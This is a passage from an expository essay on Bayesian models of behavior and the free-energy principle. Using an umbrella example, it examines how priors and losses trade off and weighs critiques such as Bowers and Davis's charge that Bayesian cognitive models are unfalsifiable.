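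When the data don't favor one pairing over another, the pairing an experimenter infers depends on the experimenter's priors. Suppose one observer of Ann's umbrella habits starts out fairly sure that her losses are about 10 for getting soaked and 2 for carrying the umbrella on a dry day. This observer will conclude that she gives rain a probability of about 0.2. Another observer, who starts out fairly sure that the losses are about 4 and 3.2, will conclude that the probability is 0.5. Watching more of her walks won't resolve their disagreement. Daunizeau and colleagues treat a strong correlation between two parameters in the experimenter's posterior as a warning sign of this problem. Experimenters can check for it before they collect data.

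Assumptions about how people make mistakes can also help distinguish between pairings of priors and losses. Many response models use a *softmax* rule, under which the odds of choosing one action over another rise exponentially with the difference in expected loss. If Ann and Ben both follow this rule, Ann takes her umbrella on 94 percent of dark days and 23 percent of clear ones, while Ben takes his on 88 and 17 percent. With two kinds of sky, other pairings still match Ann exactly, such as a prior of 0.5 with losses of 4.96 and 2.96. With three kinds of sky, only one prior fits. But if Ann sometimes forgets the umbrella, a calculation that assumes softmax errors will give the wrong beliefs for her.

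Daunizeau and colleagues accept that experiments may never refute the general hypothesis that the brain acts as a Bayesian observer. They propose comparing particular Bayesian models with rivals by their *model evidence*, the probability a model assigns to the data, averaged over its possible parameters. One rival is a minimax rule, which minimizes the worst-case risk. In the umbrella problem, this means always carrying the umbrella under a dark sky and leaving it at home on 10 out of 17 clear days, chosen at random. A minimax model could have higher evidence than a Bayesian model with a prior of 0.2. However, the same behavior is Bayes-optimal for a prior of 7/17, so the result would not count against every Bayesian model.

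### Replacing costs with beliefs about what will happen

Friston, Adams and Montague (2012), in *What is value*, tried to do without loss functions. They thought it circular to explain behavior as maximizing value if value is only whatever the behavior maximizes. They wrote that the duality between priors and costs "is resolved", in one sense, by replacing costs with prior beliefs about how one state follows another.

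The construction starts from a standard problem in control theory. An agent moves between states, its actions affect where it goes next, and each state brings a reward. Let T(s′ | s, a) be the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a. Suppose we have already solved the problem, and the best policy takes action δ(s) in state s. We then give the agent the belief

P(s′ | s) = T(s′ | s, δ(s)).

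Under this belief, which contains no actions or rewards, the agent expects the world to unfold as it would under the best policy. It acts to make its next observation as probable as possible given that expectation, so it follows the best policy.

On this account, a woman who follows "carry if dark" would see a dark sky and expect to be holding an umbrella. She isn't holding one, so she picks one up and makes the expectation true. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* has a similar example about a fish. To an onlooker, the fish is searching for food, but in the model it believes the water will carry it along so that food reaches its mouth, and its movements fulfill that belief.

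The construction doesn't need Wald's theorem, because it works for any deterministic policy δ, admissible or not. If we replace δ with "carry if clear", we get a woman who expects to be holding an umbrella under clear skies and makes sure that she is. Her belief reproduces her habit exactly, although a better rule exists for every prior probability of rain.

Friston and colleagues regard this generality as an advantage. They argue that a value function can't specify some ordinary movements, such as the loops in walking and handwriting. A pen that always moved toward positions of higher value could never trace a closed loop, because it would have to return to the value at which it began. A prior belief about the pen's path can specify such a loop.

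Writing preferences as expectations does give each policy a single description, but only by adopting a convention that omits the difference between Ann and Ben. Both carry an umbrella under dark skies and leave it under clear ones, so we assign them the same belief about what they will be holding. But only Ben would change his habits after hearing from the meteorologist, and we can't predict that from the belief they share. To predict it, we would have to separate their beliefs about the weather from their desire to stay dry.

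Friston and colleagues' best reply is that their account can explain where the prior beliefs come from. Learning can adjust them within a lifetime and evolution over generations, whereas control theory usually takes the reward function as given. This is a reason to study prior beliefs. But evolution can also shape what an animal finds rewarding, so an evolutionary origin doesn't show which description is right.

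### The mountain car

Friston and colleagues also simulated a scheme that doesn't require the best policy in advance. The agent has to park a car partway up one side of a valley, but the engine is too weak to climb there directly, so the car must first back up the opposite slope and gain speed on the way down.

They divided the possible positions and velocities into 1,024 states and gave the agent 16 time steps. At each step it could apply one of five forces, ranging from strong acceleration to the left to strong acceleration to the right. The agent already knew how the car would respond to each force. Its goal was a prior belief that it would be at rest at the parking place at the last step. It inferred from this belief which states it would pass through and which forces it would apply, and it updated these inferences at every step.

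The simulated car first moved away from the goal, then returned with enough speed to climb to it. Its path closely followed the one the agent had anticipated. The agent was not always certain which force it was about to apply, but it always applied the one it considered most probable.

The simulation shows that a belief about where one will end up can produce behavior that initially leads in the wrong direction. It doesn't show whether the goal is a belief or a preference, because an engineer could describe the same goal as a heavy penalty for finishing anywhere else. Friston and colleagues themselves say that one set of prior probabilities in the model specifies "prior costs" on control. They made these probabilities equal, so the agent had no reason to save fuel. Unequal probabilities would have made it favor some forces over others, as a penalty for using fuel would.

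### Turning losses into prior preferences

Current versions of active inference usually represent preferences as a probability distribution over outcomes, separate from beliefs about how states follow one another. In *Decision, Inference, and Information*, Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025) equate an outcome's ordinary utility with the logarithm of its preferred probability. To turn losses into prior preferences, we therefore take e^(−loss) for each outcome and divide by the total, so the results add up to 1.

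For Ann, getting soaked has a loss of 10, carrying an umbrella on a dry day 2, and being fine 0. The exponentials of the negative losses are about 0.000045, 0.135 and 1, which add up to 1.135. Dividing each by this total gives her preferences, and the same steps give Ben's.

| | Soaked | Burdened | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's loss | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Ann's prior preference | 0.00004 | 0.119 | 0.881 |
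| Ben's loss | 4 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Ben's prior preference | 0.017 | 0.038 | 0.944 |

The negative logarithms of Ann's preferences are her original losses plus 0.127. Because the conversion adds the same amount to every loss, it doesn't change what she should do.

In active inference, an agent picks the action with the lowest *expected free energy*. This is the expected negative logarithm of the preferences, minus the information the agent expects to gain about hidden states. With or without an umbrella, Ann and Ben will find out if it rains, so both actions have the same information gain. They therefore make the same choices as before, given their old priors for rain and the preferences in the table. The exchange between prior and loss is now an exchange between two probability distributions. Theorists call both distributions priors, although one describes the probable weather and the other describes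 what the person wants.

Merging probability and preference would remove the ambiguity, and some free-energy theorists have come close to doing so. Friston and colleagues define the value of an observed state as the logarithm of its probability under the agent's model, so the states an agent values most are the ones it is most likely to occupy. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues object that an outcome's probability under the agent's model is a different quantity from the agent's preference for it, although some earlier papers equated them. They treat preferences as a separate *target distribution*, outside the generative model.

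If Ann carries the umbrella only under dark skies, her model gives her a 4 percent chance of getting soaked on any day (the 0.2 chance of rain times the 0.2 chance that a clear sky precedes it). Her preference for getting soaked is about 1 in 25,000. If the predicted chance and the preference had to be equal, we couldn't describe her as someone who expects to get soaked occasionally and hates it. We would also have to say that a man who owned no umbrella and got soaked on most days preferred getting soaked.

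Equating the states an organism is usually in with the states it prefers is more plausible for something like body temperature. An animal whose temperature often strayed far from normal would soon die, so the temperatures we usually find in living animals are also the ones they need. People's aims are seldom tied this closely to what usually happens to them.

The target distribution can also exclude some preferences. Champion and colleagues study four formulas for expected free energy that theorists often treat as equivalent. One way to derive all four requires the target distribution to use the same likelihood as the agent's model. Suppose someone wants a clear sky for its own sake. The sky is dark with probability 0.8 before rain and 0.3 before a dry day, so any target distribution with this likelihood must give a dark sky a probability between 0.3 and 0.8. The loss from a dark sky can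 then exceed the loss from a clear one by at most ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. The model can't represent the preferences of someone who dislikes dark skies more than this. The restriction disappears if each state always produces its own distinct observation, because the agent can then see which state it is in.

Information gain adds another commitment, because it puts preferences on a fixed scale. Suppose a man thinks two teams are equally likely to have won last night's game. A detour past a newsstand would settle the question, an information gain of ln 2, or about 0.69. If the detour has a loss of 0.5, he takes it. If we double all his losses, the detour has a loss of 1 and he goes straight home. In Wald's theory, doubling the losses never changes a choice, and information has value only if it leads to better decisions. Wald's theorem therefore can't show that agents minimize expected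 free energy. Sweeney and colleagues call this minimization "a modeling postulate", comparable to the assumption that people maximize expected utility. They recover expected utility from it by leaving out the information term. This equivalence is between formulas, and researchers still have to find out whether people trade losses for information at the fixed rate the formula implies.

### Neural networks as Bayesian agents

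Isomura, Shimazaki and Friston (2022), in *Canonical neural networks perform active inference*, apply the theorem to brains and artificial networks. They state as a corollary that "any neural network minimising a cost function" can be viewed as performing Bayesian inference under some prior beliefs.

This doesn't follow from Wald's theorem, because the two functions measure different things. Wald's loss depends on the state of the world and the action taken. A network's cost depends on its inputs, its activity and the strengths of its connections. We could build a network whose cost is lowest when it carries an umbrella only under clear skies. It would minimize its cost, but its rule would do worse than "carry if dark" in both rain and dry weather. To call that rule Bayes-optimal with the usual umbrella losses, we would have to leave the likelihood free and choose one that makes clear skies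 a sign of rain.

Isomura and colleagues also give a derivation they describe as "without reference to the complete class theorem". It covers networks that meet three conditions. First, neural activity and changes in connection strength both reduce the same cost function. Second, each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and settles at a level given by the *sigmoid* function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Third, a chemical signal can strengthen or weaken connections some time after the activity that used them, as dopamine appears to do. The networks have a middle layer, whose neurons feed back to one another, and an output layer that chooses actions.

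A single neuron is enough to show the main idea. Let its input x be 1 under a dark sky and 0 under a clear one. Its activity y settles at

y = 1 / (1 + e^(−(wx + h))),

where w is the strength of the connection and h sets how easily the neuron fires. This is also the value of y that minimizes the cost

C(y) = y ln y + (1 − y) ln(1 − y) − y(wx + h).

Now consider a person who gives rain a probability of y after seeing the sky. The variational free energy of that belief is

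F(y) = y ln y + (1 − y) ln(1 − y) − y ln p(x, rain) − (1 − y) ln p(x, dry),

where p(x, rain) is the probability of seeing x and having rain. If wx + h equals ln[p(x, rain) / p(x, dry)], the two expressions differ only by a term that doesn't contain y, so the same y minimizes both. For Ann's prior and likelihood this requires w to be about 2.23 and h about −2.64. The neuron's activity is then 0.40 under a dark sky and 0.07 under a clear one, which are Ann's posterior probabilities of rain. Under a dark sky the lowest free energy is about 0.92, which is the surprisal of a dark sky, −ln 0.40.

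Isomura and colleagues match the terms in the same way for the whole network. Activity in the middle layer corresponds to beliefs about hidden states, and activity in the output layer corresponds to beliefs about decisions. Connection strengths correspond to the likelihood and other learned probabilities, and part of each firing threshold corresponds to a prior. The match becomes exact only after many observations, when a leftover term is small enough to ignore.

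The match depends on the sigmoid, the function that converts log odds into a probability. Some prior and likelihood fit any values of w and h, so we can read the output of any neuron of this kind as the probability of something. More than one prior and likelihood can fit the same neuron. For example, the neuron above also fits someone who gives rain a prior of 0.3 and thinks the sky is dark with probability 0.93 before rain and 0.60 before a dry day.

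The full network narrows the choice by giving each neuron two sets of connections, which Isomura and colleagues suggest thinking of as excitatory and inhibitory. Only the difference between the two affects the neuron's activity, and this difference is 2.23 for both readings. The separate strengths are about 1.39 and −0.85 for Ann's likelihood, and about 2.64 and 0.41 for the other one. A scientist who could measure the connections separately, or watch how they change with learning, could therefore tell the readings apart. The condition of a shared cost also predicts how connections should change given the neurons' activity, and experiments could show that real connections change in some other way.

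The third condition adds action, and Isomura and colleagues chose a generative model to fit the learning rule. In the network, a signal Γ between 0 and 1 represents risk. When Γ is below one half, the connections behind recent decisions grow stronger, and when it is above one half, they grow weaker. In the matching model, current risk is a cause of past decisions. If things have gone well, the decisions came from a good policy, and if they have gone badly, they came from its opposite. Isomura and colleagues acknowledge that causes don't run backwards in the real world, but they use the model because Bayesian updating in it produces the same changes as the delayed signal does in the network. This step holds by construction and requires a freely chosen generative model.

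### The maze

Isomura and colleagues tested such networks in simulated mazes. A network started at the left edge and had 20,000 time steps to reach the right edge. Its input showed which of the 11 × 11 cells around it were walls. It chose four moves at a time, from 256 possible sequences. After a stretch of movement, the experimenters set Γ to 0 if the network had moved far enough to the right, to 0.45 if it had moved right by less, and to 0.55 otherwise.

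Untrained networks wandered at random and ran out of time. Over 100 sessions they learned to reach the goal efficiently. When the signal came without a delay, the networks failed much more often, because they couldn't connect success with the earlier moves that led to it.

The experimenters also varied the thresholds that correspond to prior beliefs about decisions. With no bias, each of the 256 options had a prior probability of about 0.0039. The experimenters raised this to 0.0055 for options whose next move was to the right and lowered it for those whose next move was to the left. This bias helped the network in early sessions, but the network later did worse because it kept trying to go right even when near a wall.

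They then estimated these priors from the activity of trained networks in ten mazes and used the estimates to build copies. The copies learned new mazes at about the same rate as the originals, although the experimenters had used no data from the originals in those mazes. This is a real prediction, more specific than the claim that some prior must exist. But the experimenters knew that these simulated networks met all three conditions, so the result shows that the method can recover priors from such networks, not that brains are networks of this kind.

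The experimenters set the goal of reaching the right edge by deciding when Γ would be low. A network with a bias to the right could also be described as either expecting to go right or liking to go right. Isomura and colleagues call the threshold a prior belief, but the maze results fit either description.

### Any behavior and any preferences

*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, by Friston and six co-authors, makes the broadest claim, that for "any pair of behaviours and preferences" some priors make the behavior Bayes-optimal. This sounds closer to Wald's theorem than the wording of Daunizeau and colleagues, because it seems to fix the preferences and leave only the priors free. But the claim is false because it isn't restricted to admissible behavior.

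"Carry if clear" with the usual losses is a counterexample if "priors" means only beliefs about the weather, but not if it also includes the likelihood. Always taking the second umbrella at the door is a counterexample under either meaning, because the first umbrella has a lower loss whether or not it rains.

A defender could answer that the free-energy principle doesn't treat preferences as fixed in advance. In *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, the cost of a sequence of sensory states is its surprisal, and the sequences with the lowest surprisal are those that characterize the system. A man who takes the second umbrella every day would then prefer to take it, because that is what he characteristically does. On this reading, the claim is true by the definition of cost, so Wald's theorem adds nothing, and we can no longer say that the man is making a mistake.

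The same paper's formula for expected free energy depends on this definition. For systems without random fluctuations, the derivation rewrites the improbability of a system's actions as an expected cost minus an expected information gain. Such a system will look as if it prefers some sensations and seeks information. Friston and his co-authors deliberately use the phrase "looks as if" throughout the paper. They separate a system's internal states from the outside world by a *Markov blanket*, a set of boundary states that carry all the influence between the two. An outside observer sees only the blanket, so they write that whether the Bayesian description fits what happens inside is "a question that cannot be answered".

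The paper mentions ways to observe what is inside the blanket, including brain imaging, electrodes and post-mortem studies. Isomura and colleagues, who again include Friston, say their equivalence can be tested with recordings of brain activity. The two positions are compatible only if the question is unanswerable just for observers who never look inside. Observers who do look inside can answer it at least partly. If a neuron's activity tracked the probability of rain in Ann's model as the evidence changed, that would support the Bayesian description of her brain, and if no combination of neurons did so, that would count against it. A recording would be less help in interpreting the threshold of a neuron that makes her reach for the umbrella, because a lower threshold could mean either that she expects to be carrying it or that she wants to.

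## The charge that Bayesian models of the mind cannot fail

Psychologists have also argued about freely chosen priors and losses, mostly without reference to the free-energy principle. By 2012 they had built Bayesian models of vision, memory, reasoning, language and movement, and many described human performance as close to optimal. That year Bowers and Davis objected in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* that such models could make almost any behavior look optimal.

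Bowers and Davis argue that a Bayesian model's fit to behavior is little evidence that people are near optimal. A modeler can choose the prior, the likelihood and the utility function in many ways. In their view, modelers make or revise these choices after seeing the data, often with no other reason for them, so the revised model fits, but a different revision would have fitted different data.

Bayes' theorem supports this conclusion. Suppose a psychologist thinks there is a 0.3 probability that people are near optimal at some task. If the psychologist would find a fitting model 95 percent of the time whether or not people are near optimal, finding one leaves the probability at 0.3. If the psychologist would still find one 95 percent of the time when people are near optimal, but only 20 percent of the time when they are not, finding one raises the probability to about 0.67.

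The mathematics supports the first premise too, since anyone free to choose the prior, likelihood and loss can make any deterministic rule optimal. But psychologists rarely use all that freedom. They tend to pick a simple prior and a standard loss and change one or two things later, so whether the charge holds depends on what they changed and why. Bowers and Davis therefore go through published models one at a time.

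### Speed at low contrast

Moving objects look slower when contrast is low, which may be why drivers tend to speed up in fog. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson explained the illusion in 2002 by assuming that low contrast makes the visual evidence noisier and that people have a prior that favors slow movement. The prior lowers the estimated speed more when the evidence is noisier.

The calculation is the same as for the thermometer. Suppose the prior for speed is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 100, and the noise in the visual evidence has variance σ². The best estimate multiplies the measured speed by 100/(100 + σ²). If σ² is 1 at high contrast and 25 at low contrast, a pattern moving at 10 degrees per second looks on average as if it were moving at 9.9 at high contrast and 8 at low contrast. At 20 degrees per second, the figures are 19.8 and 16. With this prior, lower contrast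 shrinks the estimate at every speed, so nothing should look faster at low contrast.

In 2006 Thompson, Brooks and Hammett found that slow patterns did look slower at low contrast, but that people often overestimated the speed of fast ones. Stocker and Simoncelli replied that the Bayesian model could fit such results with a prior that increases at high speeds. When the noise is small, the estimate differs from the measurement by about the noise variance times the slope of the log prior, so a falling prior lowers the estimate and a rising one raises it. A modeler can see which way people err at each speed and then choose the slope to match.

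Bowers and Davis point out that nobody gave an independent reason for the rising prior. Weiss and colleagues had also admitted that they had no direct evidence for the original prior, and they had added a function relating actual to perceived contrast because it improved the fit. Bowers and Davis also doubt that a single prior for everything that moves would be optimal, because an ideal observer would expect different speeds from an oncoming car and a leaf in the wind.

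### The four-card problem

In the psychologist Peter Wason's selection task, people see four cards showing A, K, 2 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They have to say which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 2 on the other. People often choose the 2, which can't refute the rule because any letter is allowed behind it, and rarely choose the 7, which would refute the rule if it had an A behind it. Psychologists took this as strong evidence of poor reasoning.

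Oaksford and Chater argued in 1994 that the choices are close to optimal if people are looking for information about whether the letters and numbers are related. In a simplified version of the calculation, a person thinks that either every A has a 2 behind it or the letters and numbers are unrelated, and that the two possibilities are equally likely. Suppose 10 percent of cards have an A and 20 percent have a 2. If the rule holds, half the cards with a 2 have an A behind them, compared with one in ten if it does not, so turning over the 2 is quite informative. Turning over the 7 usually isn't, because even if the rule is false, only one card in ten with a 7 has an A behind it.

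The table gives the information the person expects from each card. One bit would settle the question completely.

| Card | A on 10% of cards, 2 on 20% | A on 50% of cards, 2 on 60% |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 7 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| K | 0.01 | 0.12 |

When A and 2 are rare, the two best cards are the ones people usually pick. When both are common, the 7 is the best card and the 2 is the worst. The claim that people's choices are near-optimal therefore depends on people assuming that A and 2 are rare.

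Bowers and Davis give reasons to doubt the assumption of rarity. An A and a 2 are not rare among the four cards on the table. In a related task, where people judge whether a conclusion follows from an "if" statement, the model fits only if the corresponding probabilities are fairly high, as Schroyens and Schaeken showed in 2003 by pooling 65 experiments. Oaksford and Chater answered that people treat the "if" statement as a conjecture in the card task and as an assertion in the inference task, and that only conjectures invite the assumption of rarity. They also said that the theory of the ideal solution need not account for every result, because the mental process that carries out the solution may explain some of them.

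The answer about conjectures could be right, and experimenters could test it by presenting the same statement both ways. Appealing to an unspecified mental process is riskier because, as Bowers and Davis note, a process that can explain the failures might also explain some of the successes.

Other modelers changed the utility function or the likelihood. Goalkeepers save the most penalties when they wait to see where the ball is going, but they nearly always jump early. Bar-Eli, Azar and Lurie proposed that jumping early is optimal after all, because goalkeepers feel worse about a goal they let in while standing still. This is believable, but if goalkeepers had waited, one could have called that optimal too, because they want to prevent goals. Norris's Bayesian model of reading first coded the letters in a word in a way that couldn't explain why briefly seeing "talbe" helps people recognize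 "table". Norris and Kinoshita then adopted a coding scheme that could.

### Jones and Love's different complaint

Jones and Love had already made a related criticism in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), whose main points Hahn lists in *The Bayesian boom* (2014). Jones and Love thought that Bayesian models had too few constraints because modelers seldom measured the environment or used data about mental processes. Their criticism applies even to a model that nobody has revised, whereas Bowers and Davis worry more about changes made after a model has failed.

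Jones and Love also regarded Bayes' theorem as trivial, a kind of vote counting in which the prior and the evidence each add support to a hypothesis. This is literally true with logarithms, because the log posterior odds are the log prior odds plus the log likelihood ratio. If the theorem is trivial, nearly everything we learn about the mind from a model comes from its hypotheses and their priors. They added that many of these models only restate existing theories of how the mind works.

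Chater, Goodman and colleagues replied in *The imaginary fundamentalists* that no one held the view under attack, and that Bayesian researchers do study mental processes and the environment, and do compare models. *Post hoc rationalism in science* (2011), a commentary in the same exchange, argued instead that Jones and Love had been too narrow, since Bayesian models are one example of a wider habit of calling people's judgments rational once the results are known.

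### Whether the prior is the hypothesis

Griffiths and colleagues replied that nobody can falsify the Bayesian approach directly because it is a framework, like quantum mechanics or the germ theory of disease. A framework succeeds if it leads to models with new predictions that experiments confirm, and fails if its models need constant patching. They applied the same test to rival approaches. Someone who builds a neural network chooses its architecture, learning rule, starting point and training examples, and these choices are often harder to see than the prior a Bayesian has to write down.

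Their example is the finding that the time people take to recognize a word falls roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the word's frequency. Builders of neural networks put the logarithm in because it fits the data. Norris's model instead uses a word's frequency as its prior probability, and the logarithm follows from the theory.

Griffiths and colleagues also denied that Bayesian modelers usually aim to show that people are optimal. Behavior can be optimal only for a specified problem, they argued, so a Bayesian model is a hypothesis about what problem people are solving. On this view, the hypothesis about the speed illusion was the prior favoring slow movement. Thompson's results counted against it, and the rising prior is a new hypothesis that needs its own tests.

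In their rejoinder, *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, Bowers and Davis (2012) objected that researchers do not treat the prior as the hypothesis. Weiss and colleagues called their paper "Motion illusions as optimal percepts", and the contrast function they added was not central to their theory. Norris said that the prior could include factors other than word frequency, such as the age at which people learn a word, and changed the likelihood between versions of the model, but kept the claim that reading is near optimal. Bowers and Davis added that even if we do treat the prior as the hypothesis, another prior and likelihood would probably fit just as well, which is the same problem as with Ann and Ben.

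Griffiths and colleagues describe a sound way to use Bayesian models, and Bowers and Davis show that some well-known papers did not use them that way. The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Bowers and Davis say they never claimed that Bayesian models have more adjustable parts than other models, and they agree that the framework should be judged by how productive its models are. The two sides still disagree about how often and how well Bayesian models have been compared with alternatives. Griffiths and colleagues cite a study of visual search that compared Bayesian models with seven non-Bayesian ones, and Bowers and Davis reply that such comparisons are rare and that the alternatives are often weak.

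Selective reporting is a separate concern. *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* argues that researchers select both the tasks they report and the models they apply to those tasks. If modelers mostly reported tasks that people do well, readers could overestimate human rationality even if every published model had a well-supported prior.

### Models that allow people to be suboptimal

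In *Bayesian Models of Cognition Revisited*, Tauber, Navarro, Perfors and Steyvers (2017) proposed keeping the models and dropping the claim of optimality. In their descriptive approach, a prior is part of a psychological theory about what people assume, and it may be badly wrong about the world. Researchers may estimate the prior from people's responses, and they compare the resulting model with others.

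A prior estimated in this way can still fail a test against other data. Suppose people judge a pattern moving at 10 degrees per second to be moving at 9.8 when the noise variance is 1. A modeler can choose the slope of the prior to fit that. But the error should grow in proportion to the variance, as long as the noise is small, so with a variance of 2 people should judge the speed to be about 9.6. An experimenter can measure the noise separately by finding the smallest difference in speed that people can detect. If people judged the speed to be 9.9 instead, that would count against the model, and changing the slope to fit the new result would spoil the fit to the first.

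Perception researchers have also documented many failures. Rahnev and Denison (2018), in *Suboptimality in Perceptual Decision Making*, reviewed eight classes of suboptimal decisions, including misplaced confidence and poor trade-offs between speed and accuracy. They advised the field to stop asking whether behavior is optimal and instead build detailed models of how observers decide. Yeon and Rahnev (2020), in *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives*, ran four experiments with more than two options and found that people lose most of the sensory information before they decide. Most earlier experiments had offered only two options, which can hide this loss.

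*The role of sensory uncertainty in simple contour integration* reports a test that a Bayesian model failed. Participants judged whether lines were collinear (lay along the same straight line). The researchers estimated each person's visual noise from these judgments and from a separate task about height, then simulated how accurate that person would have been with optimal decisions. When they used the noise estimated from the collinearity task, people's actual accuracy differed significantly from the simulated accuracy. A rival model also fitted people's choices better than the Bayesian one.

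These results show that researchers can and do find behavior suboptimal. They could do so because they fixed the goal as answering correctly, knew how often each answer was right, and estimated the noise. Someone defending optimality could still propose that participants had another goal or didn't believe the instructions, but would then need evidence for that.

It is harder to say why people fall short. *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference* addresses this with 24 models in which every simulated observer uses Bayes' rule to form a posterior. Some observers then choose the best response to it, while others respond partly at random. The models pair three such ways of deciding with every combination of three possible flaws, which are noisy vision, an inaccurate grasp of the prior and occasional lapses of attention. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception*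 argues for testing imprecise versions of non-Bayesian strategies as well. Otherwise researchers may mistake an imprecise Bayesian for someone using a rule of thumb, or take evidence of a Bayesian strategy as evidence of optimal performance.

Two papers from 2025 use this more modest kind of model. *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism* measured how far participants' decision boundaries, the points at which they switch from one answer to the other, were from those of an optimal observer. Participants were further from the optimum when contrast was lower, but autistic and non-autistic people did not differ significantly. The optimal observer is useful as a common standard for comparing the groups, although neither group meets it. *Perceptual learning improves discrimination but does not reduce distortions in appearance* models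 people who take account of their own uncertainty but may have mistaken beliefs, without claiming that each step is optimal.

### Measuring the parts separately

Hahn distinguishes a flexible model from a vague one. With a vague model, nobody can tell what would count against it. A flexible model makes exact predictions once someone sets its parameters. Hahn's example is Anderson's model of how people sort objects into categories. If a person has sorted n objects so far, the prior probability that the next one starts a new category is

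(1 − c) / (1 − c + cn),

where c is a number between 0 and 1 that the modeler may choose. After ten objects, this probability is 0.09 if c is 0.5 and 0.47 if c is 0.1. The model can therefore predict a few large categories or many small ones. But researchers can try every value of c, and when they did, other models fitted people's sorting better.

Some Bayesian models leave the modeler nothing to adjust, so they make exact predictions that can be wrong. In experiments in the 1960s, people drew colored poker chips from bags whose contents they knew. Suppose one bag is 70 percent red and the other 70 percent blue, and an experimenter picks one by tossing a coin. Twelve draws, with each chip returned to the bag, give eight red chips and four blue. Each of the four extra red chips multiplies the odds in favor of the mostly red bag by 7/3, so the odds are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, which is a probability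 of 0.97. The model predicts that people will give this answer, but the psychologist Ward Edwards reported in 1968 that they typically answer between 0.7 and 0.8.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) took their priors from real-world data. They asked students, for example, to predict the life span of a man who was now 18, 39, 61, 83 or 96. They used the actual distribution of life spans as the prior and assumed that the question was equally likely to come at any point in the man's life. The best prediction was the median of the posterior. For life spans, this median stays fairly steady until the man is old. Some other quantities have many small values and a few very large ones, and for these the best prediction can be a fixed multiple of the amount observed so far. Students' answers often matched the Bayesian predictions, even though nobody had chosen the priors to fit those answers.

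Bowers and Davis still weren't persuaded, because other explanations remained possible. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei had matched the results with a simple rule that used only two remembered cases for each prediction. Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish later found in new experiments that the Bayesian model did better than this rule. But Bowers and Davis suggest that students might know that people live to about 75 and add a few years for anyone older. Measuring the prior in advance prevents modelers from adjusting it to fit, but it doesn't rule out a different mental process that gives similar answers.

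Researchers can also try to measure the priors people have, which may differ from the facts. In one method, as in the game of telephone, a person studies something and reproduces it from memory, the next person studies the reproduction, and so on. Griffiths and colleagues explain that if everyone is a Bayesian with the same prior, the reproductions gradually come to match that prior. A modeler could then use that prior to predict behavior in a different task. The method assumes that people learn as Bayesians, so a failed prediction could mean that either the measured prior or this assumption is wrong.

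The charge of unfalsifiability therefore depends mostly on the second premise, that modelers choose a model's parts to fit the data it is meant to explain. Having many possible priors does much less harm when researchers choose one before they see the results. The slow-speed prior would have been far more convincing if someone had first recorded how fast things usually move across people's field of view, then predicted which speeds people would misjudge. Similarly, an interviewer could ask goalkeepers how much they mind letting in a goal while standing still, then predict which of them will wait.

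## The charge that the free-energy principle cannot be tested

Bayesian psychologists usually answer the charge of unfalsifiability by pointing to models that could have failed. Friston accepts the charge against the free-energy principle but denies that it matters. In *Of woodlice and men*, the interview in which he compared the principle to Hamilton's, he said that calling any framework falsifiable is a "category error", because only hypotheses can fail a test. He calls the testable accounts of how brains implement the principle *process theories*, and he favors predictive coding. He credits Stewart Shipp with one of its predictions, that no principal cell in the cortex sends messages both up and down the hierarchy at the same time. Finding many cells that do would be evidence against predictive coding but not against the principle, because other process theories also conform to it.

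If this defense is right and no result could lower a neuroscientist's confidence in the free-energy principle, then no result could raise it either, because the posteriors a Bayesian expects must average out to the prior. Evidence for predictive coding is therefore not evidence for the principle.

The philosopher Jakob Hohwy replied differently in *The Neural Organ Explains the Mind* (2014). Hohwy granted that a principle meant to explain everything about the mind sounds preposterous, but pointed out that the theory of evolution is just as ambitious and is true. Hohwy concluded that the principle has to be judged on the evidence, which was growing but did not yet compare with the evidence for evolution. This reply is incompatible with Friston's, because if evidence can support a claim, evidence can also count against it. Evolutionary theory, for example, requires offspring to inherit the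 traits that helped their parents survive, and biologists could have found that they don't.

Colombo and Wright (2018), in *First principles in the life sciences*, quote Friston and two co-authors as saying in 2012 that the tautology in the free-energy principle is deliberate, and as comparing it to the reasoning that I am here because I am fit, and fit because I am here. This comparison uses the empty version of "the fittest survive", which is empty only if fitness means nothing more than survival.

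### What kind of claim it is

Colombo and Wright call the principle's status "muddled". Its supporters and commentators have variously described it as a tautology, a law of nature, an imperative, a definition and an axiom. To sort these out, Colombo and Wright reconstruct the argument for the principle, using an imaginary winged snowflake that Friston and Stephan introduced in 2007.

An ordinary snowflake drifts until it reaches warm air and melts. A snowflake with wings could stay in cold air and not melt. Temperatures above freezing are improbable for snowflakes, so in the theory's terms they have high surprisal. Free energy is never lower than surprisal, so a snowflake that keeps its free energy low also keeps its surprisal low and doesn't melt.

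Much of this holds by definition. Free-energy theorists derive the snowflake's model from the states that snowflakes are typically in, and they define adaptive behavior as behavior that keeps average surprisal low, so nobody could discover a snowflake that behaved adaptively and was constantly surprised. Colombo and Wright repeat Gershman and Daw's question of whether the first amphibian out of the water should have dived back in. Dry land was surprising for it, but its descendants did well there. A free-energy theorist can answer that animals also seek new situations to reduce their uncertainty. That may be right, but the theory would also have accommodated an amphibian that dived back in.

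The direction of the claim also varies. In Colombo and Wright's reconstruction, the conclusion is that any system that minimizes its free energy will hold together. Friston wrote in 2013 that systems that do not minimize free energy cannot exist, which is the converse. A system that minimized free energy but fell apart would refute the first claim, and one that lasted without minimizing it would refute the second.

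Colombo and Wright think the principle must be true or false because it is the conclusion of an argument. Andrews (2021) disagrees in *The math is not the territory*, arguing that asking whether the principle is true is like asking whether a set of equations is true before anyone has said what the symbols stand for. Andrews separates a model's *structure*, its mathematics, from its *construal*, what a scientist takes the mathematics to represent.

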